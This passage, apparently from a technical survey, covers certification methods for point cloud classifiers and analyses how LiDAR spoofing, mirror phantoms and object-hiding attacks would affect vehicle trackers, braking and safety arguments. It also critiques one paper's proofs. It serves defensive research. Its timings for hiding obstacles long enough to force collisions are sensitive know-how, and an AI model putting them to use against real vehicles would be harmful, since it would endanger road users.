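where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b points from a. With 1,024 points, 10 of them altered, and subsamples of 16, this share is 85.4%. The attacker can decide the other 14.6% of the votes. In the worst case, those votes all belonged to the leading label and all go to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by 2 × 14.6, or 29.3 percentage points before rounding. The theorem certifies the label if its lead is larger than that. A vote of 70% to 30% is enough, but 62% to 38% is not.

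If the attacker can only delete 10 points, a lead of 14.6 percentage points is enough, because deletion removes subsamples but creates no new ones. Adding 10 points creates new subsamples, which make up 14.5% of those in the larger cloud, and the required lead is 17.0 percentage points. An attacker who can combine deleting, adding and moving points is no more dangerous than one who only moves them, so the required lead is again 29.3 percentage points.

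The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that here identifies the worst classifier consistent with the original votes. The paper also proves that the bound is tight, so nobody can certify more points without knowing more about the network.

PointGuard can't classify every possible subsample, so it draws 10,000 and computes confidence limits for the vote shares. With the default setting, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 1 in 10,000 per object. A vehicle that classifies 20 objects in each of ten scans a second produces 200 certificates a second, so it could issue up to one wrong certificate every 50 seconds on average. It would also have to classify two million small subsamples a second.

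Using subsamples of 16 points from ModelNet40 objects of 2,048 points, *PointGuard* reports a certified accuracy of 69.7% when an attacker can move 30 points anywhere. An undefended PointNet scored 0% under an actual attack of that size. When an attacker can delete 50, 100 or 150 points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%, respectively. DUP-Net scored only 3 to 4 percentage points higher under one deletion attack, and a stronger attack could lower its scores but not PointGuard's certified accuracy.

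Even a unanimous vote guarantees the classification only if more than half the subsamples are free of altered points, because the lead can't exceed 100 percentage points. With subsamples of 16 points, the attacker can therefore move no more than about 4.2% of the cloud. Smaller subsamples raise this limit, but they contain less of the shape, which lowers accuracy on clean objects.

### Votes over fixed groups

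*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes chance by dividing the cloud into groups that don't overlap. It writes each point's coordinates as text and applies a hash function (a fixed calculation that turns any text into a seemingly random number) to assign the point to one of 400 groups. A network then classifies each group, and the cloud receives the most common label.

Adding or deleting a point affects one group. Moving a point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Each affected group can take a vote from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, so the number of edits the certificate covers is

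⌊lead / (2τ)⌋,

where τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for moved ones. PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels. If that order favours the runner-up, the lead in the formula is one vote smaller.

For example, suppose 260 groups vote for the leading label, 60 for the runner-up, and 80 for various other labels. The lead is 200 votes, so switching 100 groups from the leading label to the runner-up would produce a tie at 160. The certificate therefore covers 100 added or deleted points, or 50 moved points. These limits fall to 99 and 49 if ties go to the runner-up.

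This guarantee is deterministic, so a certificate cannot be wrong by chance. Fixing PointGuard's random seed would not give it the same guarantee, because its subsamples overlap and a single added point could affect all of them in the worst case.

On ModelNet40 objects of 10,000 points, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against any 50 edits. PointGuard scored 0% in the same test, but its settings made that result inevitable. Zhang and colleagues set its subsample size to 256 points so that it would match PointCert's accuracy on clean objects. If an attacker moves 50 of the 10,000 points, only about 27% of such subsamples contain no moved points, so even a unanimous vote would not certify the classification.

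Smaller subsamples would have given PointGuard some certificates, though with much lower accuracy on clean objects in this test. PointGuard's own result is for an attack on a larger share of the cloud, with 1.5% of the points moved instead of 0.5%. PointCert with 400 groups can't certify more than 100 moved points, or 1% of a 10,000-point cloud. Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert also does better on thinned clouds, but someone choosing between the two should compare them at the number of points their own sensor produces.

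That number is often small. A pedestrian with 100 LiDAR points can't fill 400 groups. With ten groups of about ten points, a unanimous vote certifies at most five added or deleted points, or two moved points. PointCert also took up to half a second per 10,000-point object, so it would need smaller clouds, fewer groups or faster hardware to keep up with ten scans a second.

Both methods work best if the network trains on subsamples or groups, since it otherwise learns only from complete objects. A user who can't retrain the network can train a second one to fill in each group's missing surface. Zhang and colleagues found that this increased certified accuracy, though not as much as retraining did.

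A system builder can also accidentally invalidate these certificates by scaling the object before dividing it, because one distant false point then changes every coordinate that the voting stage receives. The software must therefore scale each group or subsample separately.

### Gaussian noise and the total shift

PointGuard and PointCert don't cover small errors on every point, because each point that moves at all counts as altered. Gaussian randomized smoothing covers such errors by limiting the total L2 norm of the shift. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, give the standard result. If the noisy copies get this label with probability p, which must be above one half, no shift can change it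 as long as its total L2 norm is below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The proof is again based on the worst possible classifier. Shifting the object shifts the whole distribution of its noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p, the most sensitive one has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, this classifier still gives the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and the others give it with at least that probability. This lower bound falls to one half when d reaches the certified radius.

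With σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.128. If a shift of that size is spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves 0.004, or 1 cm on a car with a radius of 2.5 m. Certifying the average shift in the attack by Xiang and colleagues (0.3032, or about 2.4 cm per point on the same car) would require p = 99.88%. On this car, the noise has a standard deviation of 25 cm along each axis, so the network has to recognise very blurred copies to be certified against much smaller shifts.

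The number of votes also limits the radius. Even 10,000 unanimous votes show with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ.

The total shift is a poor measure of change when a few points move far. *PointGuard* converts the total shift to a number of moved points by assuming that each point could move 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2. Certifying even one moved point then requires a certified radius of 3.46, which at σ = 0.5 would require trillions of unanimous votes. Smoothing scored 0% in that comparison for this reason, so the score is not evidence that smoothing is weak against small shifts.

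Even a small shift of the whole object can use up the certified radius. Moving all 1,024 points by 0.01 in the same direction produces a perturbation with norm 0.32, the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.1. But a network that first centres the object gives the same output after such a shift. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that its smoothed version is also unaffected, so only what remains of a perturbation after subtracting the average shift counts towards the radius.

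They prove a similar result for networks that ignore rotation. The software finds the rotation that best aligns the changed cloud with the original, then measures the remaining shift. In one experiment on ModelNet40, they added random shifts with a norm of 0.1, then rotated the objects by up to 10 degrees. Ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.1 certified almost nothing at 2 degrees, because a rotation of that size moves an average object by a total of about 0.55, beyond the limit of 0.32. The certificate that allows for rotation lost almost nothing over the whole 10-degree range.

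This works only if the network is exactly invariant. Training on rotated examples is not enough, because the network's output may still change slightly when an object is rotated. Schuchardt and Günnemann instead centred each object, used principal component analysis to find its axes, and averaged the network's output over all the poses those axes allow. They also derived a stronger certificate for rotation, but in this experiment it protected no objects that the simpler one did not.

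### Bounds through the network

Smoothing certifies a new classifier that votes over noisy copies. 3DCertify, which Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, certifies the original network without random sampling. It computes bounds on the output for every allowed version of the input. For a rotation by an unknown angle, it works in four steps:

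1. Bound each coordinate by straight lines in the angle, plus a margin for the curvature they miss.
2. Pass these bounds through each layer of the network.
3. At the end, check whether the correct class has the highest score throughout the range of angles.
4. If the bounds are too loose, split the range into smaller parts and certify each one.

Splitting the range of angles helps because the margin grows with the square of the angle. For a point at x = y = 0.6 and a rotation of up to 1 degree either way, the margin is less than 0.0001. For 60 degrees either way, the same calculation leaves x uncertain by about 0.73. Lorenz and colleagues therefore divided the range from −60 to 60 degrees into 60 parts. Splitting rotation about all three axes this finely would need 60³ = 216,000 parts.

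Max pooling also loosens the bounds because it combines so many points. Suppose one feature value lies between −1 and 0.25 and another, x, lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method used 1 as the upper bound on their maximum, whatever the value of x. 3DCertify uses 0.25 + 0.75x, which falls to 0.25 when x is 0. To keep the calculation manageable, 3DCertify pools at most ten values at a time and then combines the results.

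Lorenz and colleagues tested a simplified PointNet on 100 objects from ModelNet40. They calculated their percentages over only the correctly classified objects, so certified accuracy is somewhat lower.

| Change | Points per object | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis, up to 60 degrees, in parts | 64 | 95.7% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis, up to 3 degrees, in one part | 64 | 93.5% |
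| Rotation about the vertical axis, up to 3 degrees, in one part | 1,024 | 37.1% |
| Rotation about all three axes, up to 5 degrees each, in parts | 64 | 58.7% |
| Twisting, weaker and stronger setting | 64 | 76.1%, 23.9% |
| Tapering, weaker and stronger setting | 64 | 81.5%, 28.3% |

The 95.7% probably means that 88 of 92 correctly classified objects were certified, which would be a certified accuracy of 88%. Max pooling contributes a lot to the loss at 1,024 points, since an earlier method for that layer certified only 28.1% of the objects in the same test.

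A certificate for rotation assumes that the cloud contains the same surface points before and after the rotation. This is reasonable for a complete computer model. But when a real car turns by 60 degrees, one side leaves the LiDAR's view and another enters it, so the certificate does not apply.

3DCertify can also prove that a classification holds when each coordinate may move by up to a set limit. With a limit of 0.01, it certified none of a normally trained network's classifications. A training method that adjusts the network until its bounds are tight raised the certified share to 91.4% of correctly classified objects with 64 points. Accuracy on clean objects dropped from 85.7% to 77.6%, so about 71% of all objects were both correctly classified and certified. With 2,048 points, that share was about 73%.

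For a vehicle, this is the most useful of the certificates for small shifts. The limit for the 5 m car is 2.5 cm per coordinate, and the shifts in the attack by Xiang and colleagues would be within it if they were spread evenly over the points. Range noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm, as on the Oxford wall, exceeds 2.5 cm in about one reading in five, so a real scan would still exceed the limit at many points.

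Max pooling gave better results here than averaging. Its weakness to added points doesn't matter under this budget, and if no feature value changes by more than a certain amount, the maximum can't change by more than that amount either.

Bounds of this kind are hard to compute for large networks. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) and *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) use smoothing instead, but they add the noise to the parameters of the transformation. For rotation about one axis, the software turns the object by random angles with standard deviation σ and returns the most common label. The angles of successive rotations add up, so the earlier theorem applies to the angle. If σ is 10 degrees and the leading label has probability 95%, no rotation below 16.4 degrees can change the result.

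In this case the noisy copies are still intact objects, so the network can classify them much more easily than copies with noise on every coordinate. Rotations about different axes don't simply add up, so the proof for them takes more work. These methods work with a wider range of networks than 3DCertify does, but their guarantees are probabilistic, and the network must classify many noisy copies of each object.

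### A certificate based on graph frequencies

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes FreqCert, which certifies a classification against point shifts up to a total L2 limit, without adding noise. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting graph, which are patterns that vary slowly or quickly across the surface. A point's dominant frequency is the frequency of the pattern in which that point is strongest. FreqCert uses these frequencies to draw 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points each, classifies each subset, and takes a majority vote.

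The paper reports certificates up to a total norm of 0.12 on ModelNet40, but the proof does not support them. If the shift is spread evenly over 1,024 points, this norm is 0.00375 per point, or about 9 mm on the 5 m car.

The main gap is that the theorem only limits which points enter a slice. Even if a slice contains the same 128 points before and after an attack, the network receives their new positions, which may change the label. The appendix doesn't account for this when it concludes that unchanged slices give an unchanged prediction. The vote doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can move all 1,024 points slightly and so change the input for all 32 slices. A valid proof would also need a certificate for the network's response to the moved coordinates, for example from 3DCertify.

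The part about slice membership has errors of its own:

- The proof keeps the eigenvectors fixed while the points move, although the graph, and therefore the eigenvectors, depend on the points' positions. In the published algorithm, a point's dominant frequency depends only on the eigenvectors, so the proof leaves out the only way in which a shift could change it.
- One step relies on 2x + x² being less than x/2, which is false for every positive x.
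- A constant changes between two lines of the second proof. With the 128 frequencies that FreqCert uses, this makes the radius 64 times as large as the preceding condition supports. Correcting only this error would reduce 0.12 to about 0.002.
- The formula for a point's safety margin gives zero if its dominant frequency is at the centre of a band. With 32 slices, 16 such points are enough to make the certified radius zero, so the published radii probably come from a different formula.

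FreqCert may still work as an empirical defence. With DGCNN, it scored 74.8% under a gradient attack with a total norm of 1.25, but it needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence without a proof.

The comparison with smoothing is also unreliable. Zhou and colleagues used noise of 0.5, whereas Schuchardt and Günnemann used 0.1. Zhou and colleagues' smoothed classifier received almost no certificates, and none beyond 0.02. Noise of 0.5 on 1,024 points has a total norm of about 27.7, which is larger than the average norm of the ModelNet40 objects, given by Schuchardt and Günnemann as 19.17. It would typically move each point on the car by more than 2 m.

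*PointGuard* also used noise of 0.5 on ModelNet40, yet reports that its smoothed classifier was about as accurate on clean objects as PointGuard. The difference may come from training, since Zhou and colleagues do not mention training their baseline on noisy clouds. At this noise level, an object needs only 51.6% of the votes for a certificate at 0.02, and 59.5% for one at 0.12. The near-zero result therefore means that the baseline hardly worked. At σ = 0.1, a smoothed classifier would match FreqCert's reported maximum for any object with 88.5% of the votes, and its certificate would have a sound proof.

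Gaussian smoothing could certify point clouds against continuous L2 shifts before FreqCert, which Zhou and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the first framework to do so. *PointGuard* included smoothing as a baseline in 2021, and Schuchardt and Günnemann extended it in 2022, noting that TPC covers it as a special case. Zhou and colleagues object that smoothing is invalid because small shifts can change neighbourhoods and preprocessing. But the theorem holds for any classifier, including one that recomputes neighbourhoods and filters its input, provided that the software adds the noise before these steps and the attacker can't change the number of points.

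### Matching certificates to real changes

The table shows which certificates whose proofs are sound apply to which changes a vehicle may encounter. It applies when the software has already separated the object from the rest of the scan.

| Change | Possible certificate | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A few stray or missing returns on a dense object | PointGuard or PointCert | About 4% of points moved with subsamples of 16; 100 moved points with 400 groups |
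| Small range errors on every point | Gaussian smoothing, or 3DCertify with a limit per coordinate | Ordinary noise on a real scan can exceed the limit |
| Object turned about the vertical axis | 3DCertify, 3DeformRS or TPC | The turn exposes different parts of the surface |
| Roadside mirror that alters 64 points | PointGuard or PointCert, if the object has several thousand points | On an object with 1,000 points, 64 are already 6.4% |
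| Fast pulses that displace nearly every point on a pedestrian | None of these | Too few true points remain for a majority |
| False car made of 2,000 laser points | None of these | There is no true object whose label could be protected |

The attacks in the last two rows have the strongest evidence on real sensors. Certificates for classifiers are therefore more useful against stray returns and small errors than against a capable laser attack.

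### From one object to a whole scene

A detector has to find objects as well as label them, which makes voting much harder. Suppose a pedestrian has 100 points in a scan of 65,536, and the detector needs 20 of them. Each random subsample must keep about 20% of the scan. The chance that it contains none of r altered points is roughly 0.8^r, which falls from 51% for three points to below half, 41%, for four. Even if every subsample finds the pedestrian, the certificate covers at most three moved points in the whole scan. Splitting the scan into five hashed groups instead would cover only one moved point.

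The total L2 shift is just as restrictive. With noise of 10 cm and 10,000 votes, the largest radius is 32 cm for the whole scan. This allows one point to move by 32 cm, or all 65,536 points to move by 1.25 mm each. A detector whose output at each place depends only on nearby points could have a separate limit for each region. That would help against errors spread over the scan, but not against a laser aimed at one pedestrian.

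A detector also outputs a box, whose position can change gradually. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite median smoothing, a 2020 method for certified object detection. It adds noise to the input many times and takes the median of each output number. If the attacker's total shift is no larger than σ, the smoothing theorem guarantees that the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs. For example, if those percentiles put a car at 19.6 m and 20.4 m, the estimate under attack must lie between them. The software still has to match the boxes for each car across noisy runs and decide what to do when some runs find no car.

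Segmentation labels every point, so there are no boxes to match. Lorenz and colleagues used 3DCertify on a network that labels the parts of an object, such as the wings of an aircraft. For rotations of up to 10 degrees about the vertical axis, they certified 95.6% of the correctly labelled points. Fischer and colleagues (2021), cited by Zhang and colleagues, extended randomized smoothing to point cloud segmentation. Random sampling is less reliable on a full scan because there are so many labels. With a 0.1% chance of error per point, about 66 of 65,536 certificates could be wrong, so the software needs stricter confidence limits and more votes.

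Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras. Smoothing can treat the camera image as fixed and add noise only to the point cloud, since the theorem holds for any classifier. The certificate then covers an attacker who changes only the LiDAR data. If the attacker can also change the image, for example by placing an object that both sensors detect, the budget and the proof must cover both inputs.

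## Judging the effect on the vehicle or robot

If a detector misses a pedestrian in one scan, whether this causes harm depends on the tracker and planner that use its output. The tracker links detections from successive scans into moving objects, and the planner then decides whether to brake or steer. Either stage can compensate for an error or make it worse.

A typical tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next scan and pairs the prediction with a nearby detection. If no detection fits, it keeps the predicted object for a short time, so a single missed detection has little effect. Many trackers also wait for detections in several scans before they confirm a new object, which filters out brief false detections.

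Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones and mapped how each attack's errors could spread. In their scheme, a false object that appears in fewer than 90% of scans can still fool a tracker, which fills the gaps and passes on a steady object. A false car within 5 m would cause hard braking but is difficult to create on newer sensors. One farther away can have the same effect if it seems to be moving into the vehicle's path, because the planner reacts to its predicted position. The maps rest on expert judgement, so they show possible routes to harm but not how likely each one is.

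Some detectors combine several scans. *ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks on these detectors, with more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. When an attack starts, the detector's memory still holds clean scans. False scans gradually replace them, an effect that tests on isolated scans can't measure.

### How long an object must stay hidden

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a broken-down vehicle. Its LiDAR completes ten scans a second, and the detector normally finds the vehicle at 100 m. The software confirms an object once the detector has found it in three consecutive scans. The brakes respond 0.2 seconds later and slow the car at 6 m/s².

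The braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 25²/(2 × 6) = 52.1 m.

The car covers another 5 m before the brakes respond, so the third detection must come while the car is at least 57.1 m from the obstacle. The car reaches that point 1.72 seconds after the scan at 100 m, so the last useful scan is at 1.7 seconds, and the first of the three detections must come by 1.5 seconds.

If an attacker hides the obstacle in the 16 scans from 0 to 1.5 seconds, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, and the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s (18 km/h). If the attack lasts 20 scans, the impact speed rises to 12 m/s (43 km/h). An attack that starts after confirmation is harder, because the tracker keeps the lost object for a while and the car may already be braking.

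An attack can cause a collision even if it fails in some scans. If it hides the obstacle in a random 70% of scans, a tracker that needs three detections in a row confirms the obstacle within 1.7 seconds (18 scans) in only 28% of approaches. The other 72% end in a collision unless the car can steer away. A tracker that accepted any three detections within the 18 scans would confirm the obstacle in time in 94% of approaches, but it would also confirm more false objects. Real misses tend to come in runs, so a tester should replay recorded attacks through the actual tracker instead of relying on these percentages.

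Under the same assumptions, a car travelling at 60 km/h must first detect the pedestrian from about 30 m away to avoid the collision. In the moving-car test by Sato and colleagues, the fast-pulse attack hid a pedestrian almost continuously from 70 m to 20 m, so a car that relied on LiDAR alone would be unable to stop in time.

### What cruise control and emergency braking do with bad detections

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied the last stages of this chain in simulation. They altered the detector's output instead of the point cloud and passed it to a tracker, an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control. The braking system acts when the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. For comparison, they also ran each of the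 six driving scenarios 120 times without altering the detector's output.

| Error in the detections | Result with the error | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s on a highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs | No collisions |
| False object on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | Emergency braking only for real hazards |
| Distance 20% too long on a highway | Time to collision below 1 s in 18.7% of runs | Never below 1.6 s in any scenario |
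| Detections that come and go | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | None |

The first result is the most serious. When the car ahead reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. A tracker that keeps the old object for longer would reduce this delay. In 38.7% of the runs where the vehicle braked for a false object, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds of travel, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

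The percentages should be read with caution, because Ganiuly and colleagues don't name the simulator and some of their figures for error-free runs conflict. They report emergency braking in 6.1% of these runs, yet the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second threshold that triggers braking. They also report that peak deceleration never exceeded 6.0 m/s², but elsewhere they give values above 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases.

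The braking rule is also weak without an attack. When the car brakes at 6 m/s², a trigger of 1.2 seconds prevents a collision only up to a closing speed of 14.4 m/s (52 km/h), even if the brakes respond instantly. In the worked example, the car would start braking 30 m from the broken-down vehicle and hit it at about 16 m/s. The rule suits a car following another at a similar speed, but not one approaching a stationary obstacle on a highway.

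Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards to the controllers. Waiting for three consecutive detections before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. That is plausible, since 72.6% of the false objects that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who can sustain a false object for longer can defeat this rule. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles, by 0.2 seconds or 5 m of travel in the worked example. Limiting how fast the braking command can change stopped the repeated braking in 78.5% of affected runs. The third safeguard slows the vehicle when detections become unstable. It reduced collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% when the car ahead disappeared, but lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

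### A phantom from a mirror

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors record next. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues, together with a software defence.

MirrorGuard looks for large, flat, upright surfaces and examines the points that seem to lie behind them. It relies on three consequences of reflection:

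- The line from the sensor to a false point must pass through the mirror.
- The mirror is opaque, so no direct return can come from behind it.
- The light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the return keeps only ρ² of its strength, so the phantom looks dark.

If these signs persist over several scans, MirrorGuard deletes the points before the detector receives them. In nine recordings of real mirrors, it removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and wrongly deleted 483 of the 22.9 million other points.

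The recordings also show that the detector's output alone is not enough to judge an attack. Autoware's CenterPoint detector labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 scans that contained one, but Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, whatever its label. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, a tracker placed the phantom in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans, and with MirrorGuard in only 1. The recordings contain no planned route, so Bouferroum and colleagues estimated the path from the vehicle's movement. Although the two sets of scans differ, a tester who counted only phantoms labelled as cars would clearly have underestimated the risk of the vehicle stopping.

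In the closed-loop simulation, Autoware drove past a mirror ten times at each of two mirror angles. It stopped in all 20 drives without the defence and in none with it. The stops were short, with a median of 0.88 seconds at one angle, but they could still cause collisions. Bouferroum and colleagues added a following car that took 1.75 seconds to react, and this car hit the Autoware vehicle in all five drives without the defence and in none of the five with it. The Autoware vehicle normally slowed to about 2 m/s here, so the collisions were probably minor.

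Brightening the phantom to about twice its natural brightness weakens MirrorGuard's darkness test. With the brighter phantom, MirrorGuard removed 89.3% of its points in the recordings, and the simulated vehicle still never stopped. MirrorGuard covers only flat, stationary mirrors with a single reflection, and it does not address mirrors that hide objects. It also needs about four scans of the phantom. At 35 km/h it missed one phantom in five drives at each of two mirror angles, but those phantoms appeared in only three scans, and Autoware's tracker barely picked them up.

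However, the defence holds back points near a suspected mirror until it has checked them, so they reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. At 30 km/h the vehicle travels 6.1 m in 0.73 seconds. On average this affects only about 5% of a scan, but those points could include a real pedestrian beside a shop window. A builder should test that case before adopting the defence.

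### Additional LiDARs

A second LiDAR can fill the gap that an attack leaves in the first one's data. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested this on 3,115 simulated scenes in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They compared a single roof LiDAR with a stacked pair about 7 cm apart and a row of three with 55 cm between neighbours. The software merged the points from all the sensors before detection, and every attack hit only the central sensor.

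One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points 1 to 3 m backwards. At full strength, its success in hiding vehicles was about 75% lower with two LiDARs than with one, and 83% lower with three. The other attack deleted every point in a sector up to 40 degrees wide, and its success was about 65% lower with two LiDARs and 83% lower with three. Under the first attack, the detector found about 30% of vehicles with one LiDAR and more than 99% with two or three. The pedestrian results are too weak to use because the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians with one LiDAR even without an attack.

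These gains depend on the attacker hitting only one sensor. A beam aimed from the roadside would probably cover two LiDARs 7 cm apart, and an attacker using fast pulses doesn't have to time them separately for each. The three-sensor layout is a more credible defence, but Lee and colleagues did not test attacks on several sensors at once. Sensors that are farther apart or use different wavelengths should be harder to attack together.

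Collisions won't necessarily fall by the same percentage as the attack's success rate, because they also depend on whether the same objects stay hidden from scan to scan. Suppose a third LiDAR cuts the attack's success from 90% to 15% of scans, an 83% reduction. If successes are independent from scan to scan, the chance of hiding an object in 16 consecutive scans falls from 18.5% to practically zero. But if the same 15% of objects stay hidden in every scan, those objects remain fully at risk. The study measured detection without a driving vehicle, so its results don't show which case applies.

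### When a camera helps

A camera helps if it independently measures whatever the attack has falsified. It exposes false LiDAR points on an empty patch of road because its image shows no car there. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks that add such points generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

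The same study introduced an attack that gets past this check. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a car's outline in the image fits any position inside a long pyramid that starts at the camera. False points in this pyramid, in front of or behind the real car, are consistent with the image. In one example, a car 25 m away had 238 true points, and adding 20 false ones about 7 m behind it shifted the car's detected position. Between 15 and 40 m, nearly every car was vulnerable to at least one combination of point count and distance. The researchers tried many combinations per car, so a single attempt may succeed less often.

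The attack also worked on a tracker that rejects sudden jumps, provided the false position moved gradually. Over one second, five sets of 60 false points made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which would lead an adaptive cruise control to speed up. In a test with the Apollo driving software, false points in front of a real car caused emergency braking. Hallyburton and colleagues altered recorded sensor data and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator, so the test was not fully closed-loop. In the laser experiments, both the attacking device and the victim's LiDAR were stationary.

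In the news article *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022), Miroslav Pajic, who led the research at Duke University, suggests using stereo cameras as a check because they also measure distance. This helps less at long range, where stereo measurements are less accurate. With cameras 30 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel, the distance error is about 1 m at 25 m and 6 m at 60 m. A car displaced by 7 m would therefore stand out at 25 m but hardly at 60 m.

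The result also depends on how the software resolves disagreement between sensors. Suppose a LiDAR under attack misses 90% of obstacles, the camera misses 10%, and the misses are independent. Accepting an object that either sensor detects leaves 9% of obstacles missed, while requiring both to agree leaves 91%. The first rule therefore misses fewer obstacles but accepts more false objects. There is still little evidence on such systems. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only four had been tested on systems that combine sensors.

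### Robots outside road traffic

According to the same survey, ground robots and drones typically avoid nearby obstacles directly, while self-driving cars also track other road users and predict their movements. A false obstacle may therefore pass through fewer filters on a robot. Low speed partly compensates. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in 1.1 m. With the confirmation rule and brake delay from the worked example, it needs to first detect a person only about 1.7 m away. An attacker would have to keep the person hidden until the robot was closer than that, and a contact bumper or separate short-range sensor could still limit the harm.

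Errors in the estimated position may be the larger problem. Nagata and colleagues (2025) describe the first real-world spoofing attack on the localization of a LiDAR-equipped robot travelling a long distance. A warehouse robot with 50 cm of clearance could hit a rack if its position estimate is off by 1 m. A wheeled robot can stop when its position is doubtful, but a drone still needs a position estimate to hover in place. Drones stabilise themselves mainly with inertial sensors, so a false LiDAR scan is more likely to send a drone to the wrong place than to make it tumble.

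### From test results to a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For road vehicles, two standards and one regulation set the framework for this argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, test known scenarios and search for unknown ones. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a phantom object created accidentally by a shop window but not one created by a mirror that somebody placed on purpose.

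ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, covers deliberate attacks. Developers following it identify threats, rate each one's impact and feasibility, and decide how to treat the risk. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an approved cybersecurity management system, assess and treat the risks for each vehicle type, and monitor vehicles in use for attacks. Neither document specifies how many false LiDAR points a vehicle must withstand, so the developer has to choose and justify that number.

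For the broken-down vehicle in the worked example, the argument could look like this:

| Part | Claim or decision | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | At 90 km/h, the car confirms a stationary vehicle less than 57 m away | Braking distance on wet roads and with worn tyres |
| Realistic attacker | One person at the roadside with a laser that tracks the car, but no access to the camera | Tests above 60 km/h |
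| Tested budget | Nearly all points in a window 20 degrees wide move to random ranges for 3 s | The same test on the vehicle's own LiDAR |
| Remaining risk | Fewer than 1% of attacked approaches end in a collision | About 300 varied approaches without a collision |
| Run-time monitor | An alarm if points in one window scatter randomly, or if camera and LiDAR disagree | False alarms over long drives in all weather |
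| Fallback | Slow to a speed at which the camera alone is enough | The camera's reliable range by day and night |

The figure of 300 approaches is used because, if the true collision rate were 1%, a tester would still have a 5% chance of seeing no collision in 299 independent runs. MirrorGuard prevented every stop in 20 closed-loop drives, which rules out only failure rates above about 14% at the same 95% confidence. Even that limit applies only to very similar scenes, since the ten drives at each mirror angle differed only in when the software started.

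The risk is stated per attacked approach because researchers staged all the attacks, so the tests don't measure how often attacks happen. Sato and colleagues, for example, ran their tests with driving software at night on a private road and kept other people away. None of the research papers discussed here documents a deliberate LiDAR attack on a vehicle in public service, but incident reports would be needed to establish whether any has occurred. Pajic considers roadside laser attacks on individual passing cars unlikely and sees much more risk for valuable military vehicles. He also warns that an attacker who could create the false points through software could reach many cars at once.

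A monitor also needs testing in ordinary driving, since each false alarm may slow a vehicle for no reason. MirrorGuard deleted no points in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, but at ten scans a second these cover only about eight minutes, and a fleet needs results over thousands of hours. The monitor must also suit the attack. Bouferroum and colleagues tested two earlier defences against false laser points, CARLO and ADoPT, on 191 mirror phantoms, and both missed all of them.

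The fallback should not be an emergency stop, because an attacker could then stop the car simply by triggering the alarm. A safer choice is the highest speed at which the car can stop within the range of the sensors it still trusts. If the camera reliably finds obstacles at 40 m and the total delay is 0.5 seconds, the speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 40,

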